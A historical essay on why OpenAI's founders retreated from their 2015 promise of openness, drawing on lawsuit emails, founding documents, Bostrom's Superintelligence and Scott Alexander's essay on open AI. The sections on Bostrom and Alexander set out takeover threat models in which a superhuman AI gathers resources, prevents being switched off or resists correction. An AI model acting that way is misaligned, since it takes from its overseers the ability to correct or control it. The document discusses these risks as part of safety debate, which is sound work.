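# Safety arguments behind OpenAI's early retreat from full openness

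## What OpenAI promised in 2015 and how its private emails became public

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders said they would publish their work and spread the technology widely. Three weeks after the launch, they agreed by email that they should share less as advanced AI came nearer, and the company did share less over the following years.

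People still dispute why the founders changed their minds, or whether they did. One explanation rests on safety arguments, which are reasons to share less because a powerful system could cause accidents, be misused or escape control. People outside OpenAI made such arguments to the founders early on. The other explanation is that openness helped OpenAI compete for researchers while it was small, and secrecy later protected its lead and its funding. Most of the evidence is in private emails, which became public only because two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, ended up on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

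### The promise

In 2015 Altman, who ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, and Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, became co-chairs of the new laboratory. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher hired from Google, became research director. Brockman and Sutskever signed the launch post of 11 December, in which OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and announced $1 billion in pledges.

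In a single sentence on publishing, OpenAI promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The sentence did not require them to publish, and it made no exception for dangerous results. Brockman and Sutskever wrote elsewhere in the post that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but they drew no conclusion from this about what to publish.

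The post was also meant to recruit staff, so its promise of openness served a competitive motive from the start. Three days before it was published, Musk told Altman by email that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". His draft of the opening included an aim to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". In the published version, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", which could mean either the technology itself or its benefits. It isn't clear from the emails why the wording changed.

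The founders gave another reason that month in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Altman as wanting AI to be "made freely available to everyone", which he contrasted with a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Greenspun's blog post *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023) reprints that remark with the reasoning behind it, which was that many competing AI systems would hold each other in check, much as people band together to stop a wrongdoer. For this to work, outsiders had to be able to build on OpenAI's source code. The founders were therefore presenting openness as a protection, and anyone who wanted them to share less had to overcome that belief as well as their interest in hiring.

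### What "open" can mean

The founders spoke interchangeably of giving away code, patents, "AI" and the benefits of AI, though these are different things. OpenAI's legal filings also varied. In its application for charitable status in California, quoted in Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", but in its certificate of incorporation it promised open source only "when applicable".

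| What a laboratory can share | What an outsider gains | OpenAI's early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | A method that a skilled team can rebuild | Encouragement to publish |
| Source code | Working programs, though perhaps not the computers to run them at full scale | Encouragement to publish |
| Patents | Legal permission to use an invention | A promise to share, if it had any |
| Trained models | A finished system, ready to run and adapt | None in the launch post |
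| Training data | Material for building a similar system | None in the launch post |
| Plans and capabilities | Advance knowledge of what is coming | A stated wish, in the charity application |
| Safety methods | Ways of making other systems safer | None separate from research in general |
| Benefits | Useful products or a share of the gains, without the science | The central aim |

The last row is benefit-sharing, which a laboratory can practise while withholding everything in the rows above. Those rows are forms of openness, and their risks differ. Releasing a trained model, for example, gives people the result of months of expensive work that they would still have to do if they had only a paper on the new training method.

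The founders tied their later caution to the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Brockman and Sutskever didn't use the term in the launch post, but wrote of "human-level AI", which would match "human performance on virtually every intellectual task". By 2019 Brockman was defining AGI as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the complaint, Musk's lawyers defined it as a machine with humanlike intelligence across a wide variety of tasks, which seems a lower standard. A plan to share less as AGI approaches leaves a lot of room for judgement when nobody has fixed what counts as AGI or how close it must be before sharing is reduced.

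### How the documents came out

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and first sued OpenAI in February 2024. OpenAI's leaders released the first emails themselves on 5 March 2024, in a reply to the suit published under the names of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other founders (OpenAI, 2024). The reply had numbered notes to four sets of emails that they had selected. In three of them, Musk called for a $1 billion funding announcement, endorsed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and warned that the laboratory needed billions of dollars a year. In the fourth, from January 2016, Sutskever argued for becoming less open and Musk answered "Yup".

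On 14 November 2024, Musk's lawyers filed a 107-page amended complaint in federal court in California. It cited more than twenty exhibits, including emails dating from Altman's first approach to Musk in May 2015 to the creation of OpenAI's for-profit arm in March 2019. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk escalates Altman legal feud casting OpenAI as monopolist* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded the next day with a link to its own collection and said that Musk's emails "continue to speak for themselves". On 13 December, OpenAI (2024) added a larger set, which it arranged as a timeline.

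Much more material became public in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists partial depositions (sworn questioning before trial) of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and others from 2025. Brockman's private diary came out in the same weeks, and Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, judged it likely to be a major problem for the defence. OpenAI objected to how Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary, and it published longer passages.

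The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026. In *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California limited both sides to the exhibits on their lists and told the lawyers to make each admitted exhibit public by three o'clock the same day. More emails from 2015 became public as a result. In one, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Musk proposed the name "Freemind" to contrast with DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought in 2014.

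Testimony is harder to check than the exhibits. Musk took the stand on 28 April, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, but live audio began only on 4 May, and the notice from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), prohibits recording. Anyone quoting a witness therefore depends on reporters' notes or the official transcript. The jury also didn't see everything the public saw. The Next Web described a text message in which Musk sounded out Brockman about a settlement. A court filing made the message public, but the judge kept it from the jurors. Two weeks into the testimony, the reporter for Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had seen no smoking-gun document. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*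 (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle why OpenAI became less open.

### What selection and redaction do to the evidence

Both sides quoted emails about openness but ended the quotations just before the awkward part. In the text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's view that it was "totally OK to not share the science", followed by an ellipsis. In the email, Sutskever goes on to say in a parenthesis that sharing everything is the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Readers who don't follow the post's numbered note to the email see the principle but miss the competitive motive.

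Musk's lawyers did much the same in the *First Amended Complaint*. They quoted at length from Altman's proposal of 24 June 2015, including his plan for a foundation that would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. They stopped quoting just before a sentence that weakens Musk's claim that he paid for open research. In that sentence, Altman foresaw an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't".

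Musk's lawyers and OpenAI disagree about what Musk wanted in the 2017 negotiations. His lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. In the call notes quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and takes the form of a B-corp or C-corp, which are both for-profit companies. The longer passage changes the meaning, and OpenAI has the stronger case on this point. Its other corrections favour it less clearly. In the fuller diary entry, Brockman still writes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk, and OpenAI's version is itself an excerpt, with a gap marked in the middle and red highlighting added by the company.

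Redaction causes a different problem, since readers can see that something is missing but can't tell what. The December 2024 release includes text from July 2017 in which Brockman sets out a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit company to "Government project (when: ??)". The lines that follow are redacted, and they might concern national security, a named person or money. Redacted names matter as much. The copies of the January 2016 emails released in 2024 conceal who wrote to warn Musk against openness, and a warning from a rival laboratory means something different from a warning from a disinterested friend.

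The released emails are also skewed toward one subject. The parties were fighting over whether Musk had accepted a for-profit OpenAI, and they searched the files with that in mind. None of the twelve entries in OpenAI's December timeline covers publishing research. The thin record is therefore not good evidence that the founders hardly discussed the dangers of publishing. They also talked by phone and in person, and only some of those conversations left notes. The emails are fairly reliable on what they do cover, especially where a passage hurts the side that released it.

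### Three tests of influence

With a record like this, finding a safety argument in an email isn't enough to show that it moved anyone. Three checks help.

On 20 November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The blogger Scott Alexander published his essay against open AI four weeks later. If the founders already believed that safety could justify limiting openness, that belief can't have come from the essay, though the essay may have strengthened it or changed their reasons for it. They may also have met similar arguments earlier from someone else.

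People may give a reason in public only for show, so it is more credible when they also give it in private. Altman did this with "individual empowerment," using the phrase in his June 2015 email to Musk and again in the interview with Levy. But in that email he was also asking Musk to join the governance board and to back the project in public, which would help with recruiting, and Musk's lawyers later accused Altman of having "feigned altruism" to win Musk over. Brockman's diary is better evidence of motives than any letter to a possible backer, because he had nobody to persuade.

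Withholding a powerful system can protect both the public and the company's lead, so it is useless as evidence of motive. Motive is easier to judge when the two aims conflict. Giving safety methods to competitors, for example, is better evidence of principle than keeping a profitable design private, because only the first requires a sacrifice. OpenAI accepted roughly this standard on an early version of its mission page, where it ruled out keeping information private "for private benefit" and expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The standard is hard to apply to OpenAI's first few years, when it had almost nothing to sell and caution could harm little besides its reputation and recruiting.

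## Plans to hold back dangerous work before the launch, 2015

About six months before their laboratory existed, Altman and Musk began discussing what it should release. Altman twice privately proposed a formal check on dangerous releases, but OpenAI's bylaws never included it. In the same weeks as those proposals, he and Musk drafted public language about spreading AI as widely as possible. They did not explain in their released emails how the two ideas fitted together.

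### From a "Manhattan Project" to a "second key"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The full message appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a transcription of documents from Musk's lawsuit by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails. Altman suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and try to hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

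Altman wrote nothing about publishing. He modelled the project on a secret weapons programme, and a technology can formally belong to the world even if very few people know how it works. He also didn't say why Google shouldn't be first. He may have thought Google was careless or too powerful, or just wanted to win.

He gave a fuller reason on 24 June, in the longer plan that also became public through Musk's lawsuit, according to The Decoder. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". On openness, he wrote only that there would be an "ongoing conversation" about what to open-source.

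Altman also proposed a board of five to oversee the technology: himself, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. He wanted the researchers' financial rewards to be unconnected to what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk answered "Agree on all" that night.

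The first detailed plan already left open-sourcing to case-by-case judgement. Altman didn't connect that judgement to the line about safety, so danger was not necessarily going to be the test. A laboratory might also keep code private to protect a patent or please a donor.

By October, Altman had proposed a "Safety Board" in an email, which Field summarises in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a running list of trial exhibits for the news site The Verge. Altman and Musk would be the board's first two members, and they might add three more over the following year. Altman described it as the "'second key' for releasing anything that could be dangerous". The phrase recalls nuclear missile crews, in which two officers must each turn a key before a launch. Presumably the people running the laboratory would hold the first key. Field quotes only a few phrases, so it isn't clear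 what would have counted as dangerous or whether one member could block a release.

In the same email, Altman asked Musk for money, starting with a $100 million commitment, which makes it harder to tell why he proposed the Safety Board. Musk had been warning in public for more than a year that AI could be catastrophic, and Altman was offering him a seat on the board that would rule on dangerous releases. Altman may have believed in the idea, but he also had a strong reason to mention it to Musk.

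Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". The Tech Emails Files, a searchable collection of court documents, lists his reply as part of an exchange about donations. He could have meant a dangerous direction, or just one he disliked.

On 20 November, Altman proposed a bylaw that would have required the board's consent before the release of certain technology. It dropped the October plan's separate Safety Board and gave its veto to the ordinary directors, who would be Altman, Musk and Sutskever, with two outsiders to follow. It also narrowed the check from "anything that could be dangerous" to technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". A program that helped criminals write convincing fraud emails would have needed the extra approval under the October plan, but probably not under the November bylaw.

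The November plan was stronger in one respect, because Altman wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to the rule. That would have told recruits about it before they joined and might have let OpenAI enforce it against anyone who published without permission.

Musk did not address the rule in his reply. He objected that the laboratory sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator and that paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. He thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI published the exchange in December 2024 to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit structure from the start. Altman's sentence about dangerous technology had no bearing on that argument, so OpenAI probably didn't choose the email because of it, which makes the sentence better evidence than most of what the two sides released.

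### "Freemind" and the public drafts

Musk soon wrote in favour of the opposite aim, wanting an independent nonprofit devoted to "strong AI distributed widely to humanity", in another November email that Field summarises. He suggested the name "Freemind" to convey "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all". According to Digital Today, relaying a Business Insider report, Musk's side submitted these emails at the trial. They suited his case that he had paid for an open laboratory.

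On 23 November, Musk was still undecided about the name, according to an exchange transcribed in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Brockman had proposed "Axon", "AI Summer" and "Difference Engine". Musk thought "Axon" sounded too much like the oil company Exxon. Besides "Freemind", he liked "Freeman", after the scientist hero of the video game Half-Life, partly because it suggested the founders' goal of "maximum freedom of action for humanity". A laboratory could pursue that goal without giving away any code. By the next morning, Musk was willing to support Brockman's new suggestion, "Cogito", Latin for "I think".

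OpenAI's name is weak evidence of what its founders had agreed to publish, though people who accuse the company of betraying its principles often point to it. The founders settled on the name late, after considering several others that had nothing to do with sharing. Musk proposed "Open AI Institute" on 3 December, eight days before the launch.

The drafts of the launch announcement are stronger evidence. On 8 December Musk and Altman each wrote an opening that promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". In his version, which Field quotes, Altman wrote that the laboratory could do this because it was free from financial obligations. Neither man mentioned board consent or any exception for dangerous work, and the launch post had no such exception either.

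The public and private positions could both have been sincere. Someone can favour sharing in general and still want to withhold a few dangerous things. Altman had also called a distributed future the safest. But the announcement included the general rule without the exception he had been proposing to Musk.

### What the bylaws contain

When OpenAI registered with California's charity regulator in August 2017, it had to attach its founding documents to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). They include eleven pages of bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016, two days after the founders' email exchange about becoming less open. The bylaws don't require the board's consent to release dangerous technology, and they don't set up a Safety Board.

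The directors still had the power to stop a release, because the bylaws had the board manage all of the corporation's activities, either directly or by delegating them under its "ultimate direction". Altman's plan would have kept a dangerous technology inside the laboratory until the directors approved its release. The bylaws did not require staff to ask the board first, so staff could release such a technology unless the directors heard about it in time and objected.

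The bylaws were much more specific about money and corporate control. The members, who were the same people as the directors, had to vote on any merger, dissolution or sale of nearly all the assets. Once revenue reached $2 million, OpenAI would need an audit committee that excluded staff and anyone with a material financial interest in a company doing business with OpenAI. The board also kept ultimate control over every grant.

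Much of this reads like a standard form for a grant-making charity, so the clause may be missing because the lawyers adapted a template in a hurry and nobody remembered Altman's request. Or the founders may have dropped the rule along with the plan for a Y Combinator subsidiary. The released emails don't show why it was left out.

OpenAI didn't correct the omission quickly. Twenty months later, when California's form asked for current bylaws, OpenAI supplied the version from January 2016. The form listed Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, OpenAI's president, as directors, but not Sutskever, the only AI researcher on the board that Altman had planned. A board resolution or the employment contracts, which weren't part of the filing, might still have contained a rule, but otherwise the strongest safeguard of 2015 was a proposal in an email.

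### The certificate and its later wording

The certificate of incorporation, which created OpenAI as a legal entity, did address openness. Delaware received it on 8 December 2015, the same day Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts of the announcement. In the copy OpenAI filed with California, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

This promise is weak because OpenAI had only to "seek" to open-source its technology, and the certificate doesn't define "applicable". The wording let OpenAI withhold valuable or embarrassing work as easily as dangerous work, so it was not the safety exception that Altman had proposed in November.

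Field describes one trial exhibit as the certificate filed on 8 December 2015, but the text she quotes is different. In that text, OpenAI's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI will seek to "distribute" the resulting technology for the public benefit when applicable. The passage doesn't contain the words "open source".

That can't be the original text, because the copy filed with California carries Delaware's stamp from 2015. The change must also have come after August 2017, assuming OpenAI followed the instructions on California's form to include all amendments with the original. The best evidence for the date is in Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. It cites amended articles dated 23 April 2020 for the newer statement of purpose.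 The same amendment very probably added the word "distribute", although an earlier one could have done so. Delaware requires a restated certificate to give the date of the original filing, which may be why a document from 2020 looks like one from 2015.

A company can distribute technology without sharing how it works. Selling access to a model over the internet is arguably distribution, but it isn't open source. The newer text also refers to distributing the technology's "associated benefits", which is benefit-sharing. Quoting the newer text as the founding promise makes OpenAI look less committed to open source in 2015 than it was.

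### Openness as a way to hire

Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post on 22 November, in an email that OpenAI released in March 2024. He wrote that the most important thing was for the post to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted the post to appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for recruits, but by 8 December he was telling Altman that the whole point was to attract talent.

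Openness helped OpenAI recruit because researchers build their reputations on published work. A scientist who joins a secretive lab may have little to show their next employer. OpenAI couldn't match the salaries at Google or Facebook, as Musk admitted in his draft of the announcement, but it could offer researchers the chance to publish and a mission they believed in.

Google's laboratory, DeepMind, was trying to stop OpenAI's recruits from joining. On the day of the launch, according to emails that Musk's lawyers filed, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was going to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He said DeepMind had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. About an hour later he wrote that the team felt great and was joking that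 DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

Brockman gave the figures two months later. OpenAI first offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it raised each offer by $100,000 and asked the members to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, more than four times his new OpenAI salary. However, OpenAI also gave the founding team some Y Combinator stock.

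The researchers' joke was about doing right, and Altman didn't report anyone citing the freedom to publish. Still, the founders had a strong competitive motive to sound as open as possible that month, and little immediate safety reason not to, since they had no powerful system to withhold. A clause about withholding research would have been awkward to show to someone DeepMind was courting. This explanation for the clause's disappearance isn't in any of the emails, but it is about as plausible as a lawyer's oversight.

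### What the founders had taken from *Superintelligence*

Scott Alexander's essay came too late to have given Altman the idea of a second key. The obvious possible source is *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Musk and Altman had both publicly recommended the book before they began planning a laboratory.

Bostrom argued that a machine as capable as a human researcher might improve itself very quickly, perhaps far beyond human ability within days. Great intelligence wouldn't give it good goals. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, so its makers would need to know how to control it before they built it. The first project to succeed might also gain such a large lead that nobody could oppose it.

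He also warned about competition. If several teams are racing, each loses time by working on safety, and they may push one another to take as few precautions as possible. Bostrom suggested a norm that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity". This norm concerns sharing benefits, and a laboratory could follow it without publishing anything.

Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he praised the book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post in early March, he called for government regulation. His proposals included requiring developers who had passed a certain point to work on computers cut off from the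 internet, and having outsiders review parts of their code.

Altman was also talking to people who worked on these questions. The readers he thanked for comments on his drafts included Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Musk had direct contact with Bostrom. Both attended a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and they spoke on the same panel at Google's headquarters that August. The 2015 emails between Altman and Musk contain no reference to Bostrom or his book, and no record of a meeting between Bostrom and Altman.

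At the trial, Musk told a different story about OpenAI's origins. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the company to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over machines. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, while The New York Times placed it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If the Times is right, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan the month before. Altman, who had his own reasons for wanting to get ahead of Google, first suggested the project.

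There is good evidence that Bostrom influenced the founders' fears. They praised his book before they had a laboratory to promote, and Altman's worries in his blog posts closely match its argument. The evidence that Bostrom influenced the plan to control releases is weaker. That plan looks more like an extension of Altman's own proposals from March for outsiders to check dangerous work before it went further. Altman's posts are also better evidence of his sincerity than the October email, since he wasn't yet asking Musk for money when he wrote them.

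The founders' central decision, to start another laboratory, went against the book's warning about races. They accepted that advanced AI could be catastrophic and concluded that they should try to build it first. They also expected that spreading AI widely would make it safer, although Bostrom thought a world with many powerful systems had serious dangers of its own. He didn't publish a detailed analysis of openness in AI until after OpenAI launched.

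## The January 2016 emails on becoming less open

Six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay that used Bostrom's ideas to argue that the lab's promise of openness was dangerous. On 2 January 2016, the head of DeepMind sent the essay to Musk. Within an hour, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less as advanced AI came nearer, and Musk agreed. These emails are the clearest evidence that an outside safety argument reached the founders, though they accepted only part of the argument.

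### From a hard takeoff to a case for secrecy

*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) begins with a parable in which some worried elites in 1920 realise that the first country with an atomic bomb could rule the world. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can make from Model T engine parts, and they send the instructions to every household. A badly built bomb destroys half the planet, and the other half is destroyed within a week. Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were making the same mistake by worrying so much about who would own powerful AI that they overlooked how dangerous it might be in anyone's hands.

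Alexander quoted from the founders' interview with Levy, who had asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated this "quite a bit", and Altman thought that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander objected that they all assumed somebody could control a superintelligent machine. He wrote that he would "cry tears of joy" if Dr. Evil could do it, because that was more control than anyone had a right to expect.

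He preferred to imagine a race between two other characters, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about the danger and just wants to finish first.

Alexander's first premise was that there might be a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days or months, too fast for others to react. In his example, an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He thought this was plausible partly because evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but people went from spears to nuclear weapons in a few tens of thousands. He suggested that if you scored animals by the evolutionary work behind their intelligence, cows might get 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus*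 99.9 and modern humans 100, with almost all the differences that matter in practice falling within the last point.

He also thought that human intelligence had some incidental limits that computers don't share, such as the width of the birth canal, which restricts the size of a baby's head. Once researchers had found the basic principles, perhaps enough to build a cow-level AI, they might reach human level and then go far beyond it just by simulating more neurons.

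The second premise was that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Computers do what their programmers tell them, which may not be what the programmers meant. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can fix its maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction. People would resist too, he wrote, if aliens announced that they had created us, had meant us to eat our children, and now wanted to insert the missing gene. Testing an AI as intelligent as a cow wouldn't show that a superhuman one was safe, since the superhuman one would have many more ways to cause trouble. Dr. Good therefore needs extra time to build a safe AI.

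Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to finish his tests. Dr. Good loses that lead if he publishes his work as he goes. Dr. Amoral can then download it, run it on a supercomputer and skip the tests, even if Dr. Good decides not to switch on his own machine. Alexander wrote that this risked "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of AI research.

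The number of groups that have the code matters because each one adds a chance that somebody skips the safety work. To use invented numbers, suppose that each group able to build the machine independently has a 5% chance of skipping it. The chance that all *n* groups are careful is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one isn't is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one group, about 23% for five and 64% for twenty, even though each group's own risk stays at 5%.

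To bring the figure for twenty groups back down to 5%, each group's chance of skipping safety would have to be about twenty times lower, at roughly 0.26%. Publishing good safety methods along with the code might help with that. The 64% figure also assumes that the groups act independently. If they all learned from the same people and copied one another's habits, they would tend to be careful or careless together, and the risk would be lower. A careless group would cause a catastrophe only if it finished before the careful ones and its machine became unstoppable before they could respond, which is the hard takeoff condition.

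Alexander didn't think openness was harmful in every possible future. His view depended on how quickly AI would improve and how hard it would be to control:

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness keeps a single owner from gaining too much power | People have time to adjust many similar AIs until they cooperate |
| **Hard takeoff** | Openness could help Dr. Evil overpower a government | Openness lets the least careful group go first |

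He didn't claim to know which of these futures was coming. He argued that preventing a monopoly was too small a benefit to justify a risk of extinction, and that the founders needed a much stronger case than they had made.

### Objections and replies

Readers left almost 800 comments under the essay, and several of them doubted the hard takeoff. One, Gbdub, noticed a tension between Alexander's suggestion in the essay that intelligence might be largely a matter of adding neurons and his claim in the comments that the step from rat to human was different in kind from the step from flatworm to rat. If size were enough, Gbdub wrote, we would be hearing more about the "Blue Whale Space Program". This is a good objection. If each new level of intelligence requires new discoveries, progress will probably be slower, and Dr. Amoral will gain less by downloading a cow-level system.

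A commenter called Daniel thought researchers could test whether AI gets harder to control as it gets smarter. If a rat-level AI turned out to be full of unexpected bugs, everybody would need to know, and a nonprofit that published its results would be well placed to tell them. Alexander replied with an analogy to evolution, which got animals to reproduce by giving them a desire for sex. This worked for flatworms, rats and monkeys and stopped working only when humans invented contraceptives, so nobody could have found the flaw by studying rats.

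The analogy shows that early tests can miss a serious problem, but not that they usually do. It also doesn't affect much of Daniel's case for publishing, because he wanted OpenAI to disclose what it learned about safety, and a laboratory can do that without releasing the code for a powerful system.

Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) answered the essay three months later. He wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, and his call for transparency included open-source AI. On the speed of takeoff, he pointed to how much computing the first human-level AI would require. If it needs an enormous amount, a careless person with a copy of the code can't do much with it. This eases the worry about a lone Dr. Amoral, but not about a careless government or large company, which could afford the computers.

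Altman had already argued to Levy that openness would help defenders as well as attackers. Alexander accepted this for a slow takeoff, in which many people would have AIs of about the same ability. But he thought a hard takeoff would leave too little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled any AI. Caution would also put the defenders at a disadvantage. If they received the code on the same day as Dr. Amoral and spent six months testing it, he would be six months ahead.

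Alexander was less convincing about concentrated power, the danger that worried the founders most. He noted that people had once feared Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google then outcompeted it. He didn't expect the rich to keep AI to themselves, because software costs almost nothing to copy, and he argued that a government could break up a company that grew too strong. An AI that could defeat the US military before anyone noticed would be another case of a hard takeoff, and so a reason not to share the research. He also asked whether Larry Page would be such a bad ruler if Google secretly took over the world. He admitted that he would prefer constitutional government, but he didn't think this outcome was comparable to human extinction.

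He mostly compared how bad the outcomes would be and said little about how likely they were. Someone who thought a hard takeoff very unlikely and an abuse of power almost certain could agree with him about the stakes and still favour openness. Page was also an unfortunate example to choose for Musk, who later said that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Page.

Not everyone who worried about AI safety sided with Alexander. Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described the disagreement in *Clopen AI* and thought many people were "justifiably afraid" of letting one organisation determine the values of an AGI. She still agreed that releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be "extremely unsafe". She thought papers and data were less dangerous than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a paper. A laboratory might also publish the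 code that defines the system's goal but withhold the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could check the goal without being able to run the system.

Her distinctions show a weakness in Alexander's essay, which treats "AI findings" as one thing that a laboratory either releases or keeps. His argument is strongest for a nearly finished system that anyone with a large computer could run, and much weaker for a paper on a new training method, the kind of work OpenAI was likely to publish in 2016.

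### Fifty-nine minutes on a Saturday morning

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran DeepMind, wrote to Musk on 2 January. His name is masked in the 2024 copies but visible in the 2026 court document transcribed in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

The times in that document need some untangling. Taken at face value, they have Musk forwarding the email about two hours before Hassabis sent it. The likely explanation is that mail programs tend to show a quoted message in the local time of the person replying, and that Musk's was set to US Central time while somebody else's was on Pacific time. The messages then fall into the only order that makes sense:

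| Pacific time | Time in the document | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 8:12 | 10:12:32, Central | Hassabis writes to Musk |
| 8:18 | 8:18, no zone given | Musk forwards the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman |
| 9:06 | 11:06, no zone given | Sutskever replies |
| 9:11 | 17:11:18, universal time | Musk answers Sutskever, copying in Altman and Brockman |

Hassabis wished Musk's family a happy new year and congratulated him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then turned to the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been praising open-source AI. He asked whether Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for "some of the more obvious points", said there were other important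 considerations, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the message without comment about six minutes later. Sutskever replied 48 minutes after that, which was long enough to read the essay and write two paragraphs. Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, just under 59 minutes after the original message.

### Sutskever's answer, clause by clause

Sutskever began by summarising Alexander's essay. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then "opensorucing everything" (his spelling) would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. This accurately summarises Alexander's main argument. Sutskever stated both premises as conditions, without writing that he believed them, and gave no opinion on how likely a hard takeoff was.

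Sutskever also changed the argument slightly. His builder is "unscrupulous", which is closer to the villain in Levy's question than to Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who is mainly careless. He also made the hardware a condition, while Alexander had mentioned a supercomputer only in passing. As a leading machine learning researcher, Sutskever probably found it obvious that code alone wouldn't be enough. The condition limits the danger to the few organisations that could run such a system, which in 2016 included Google.

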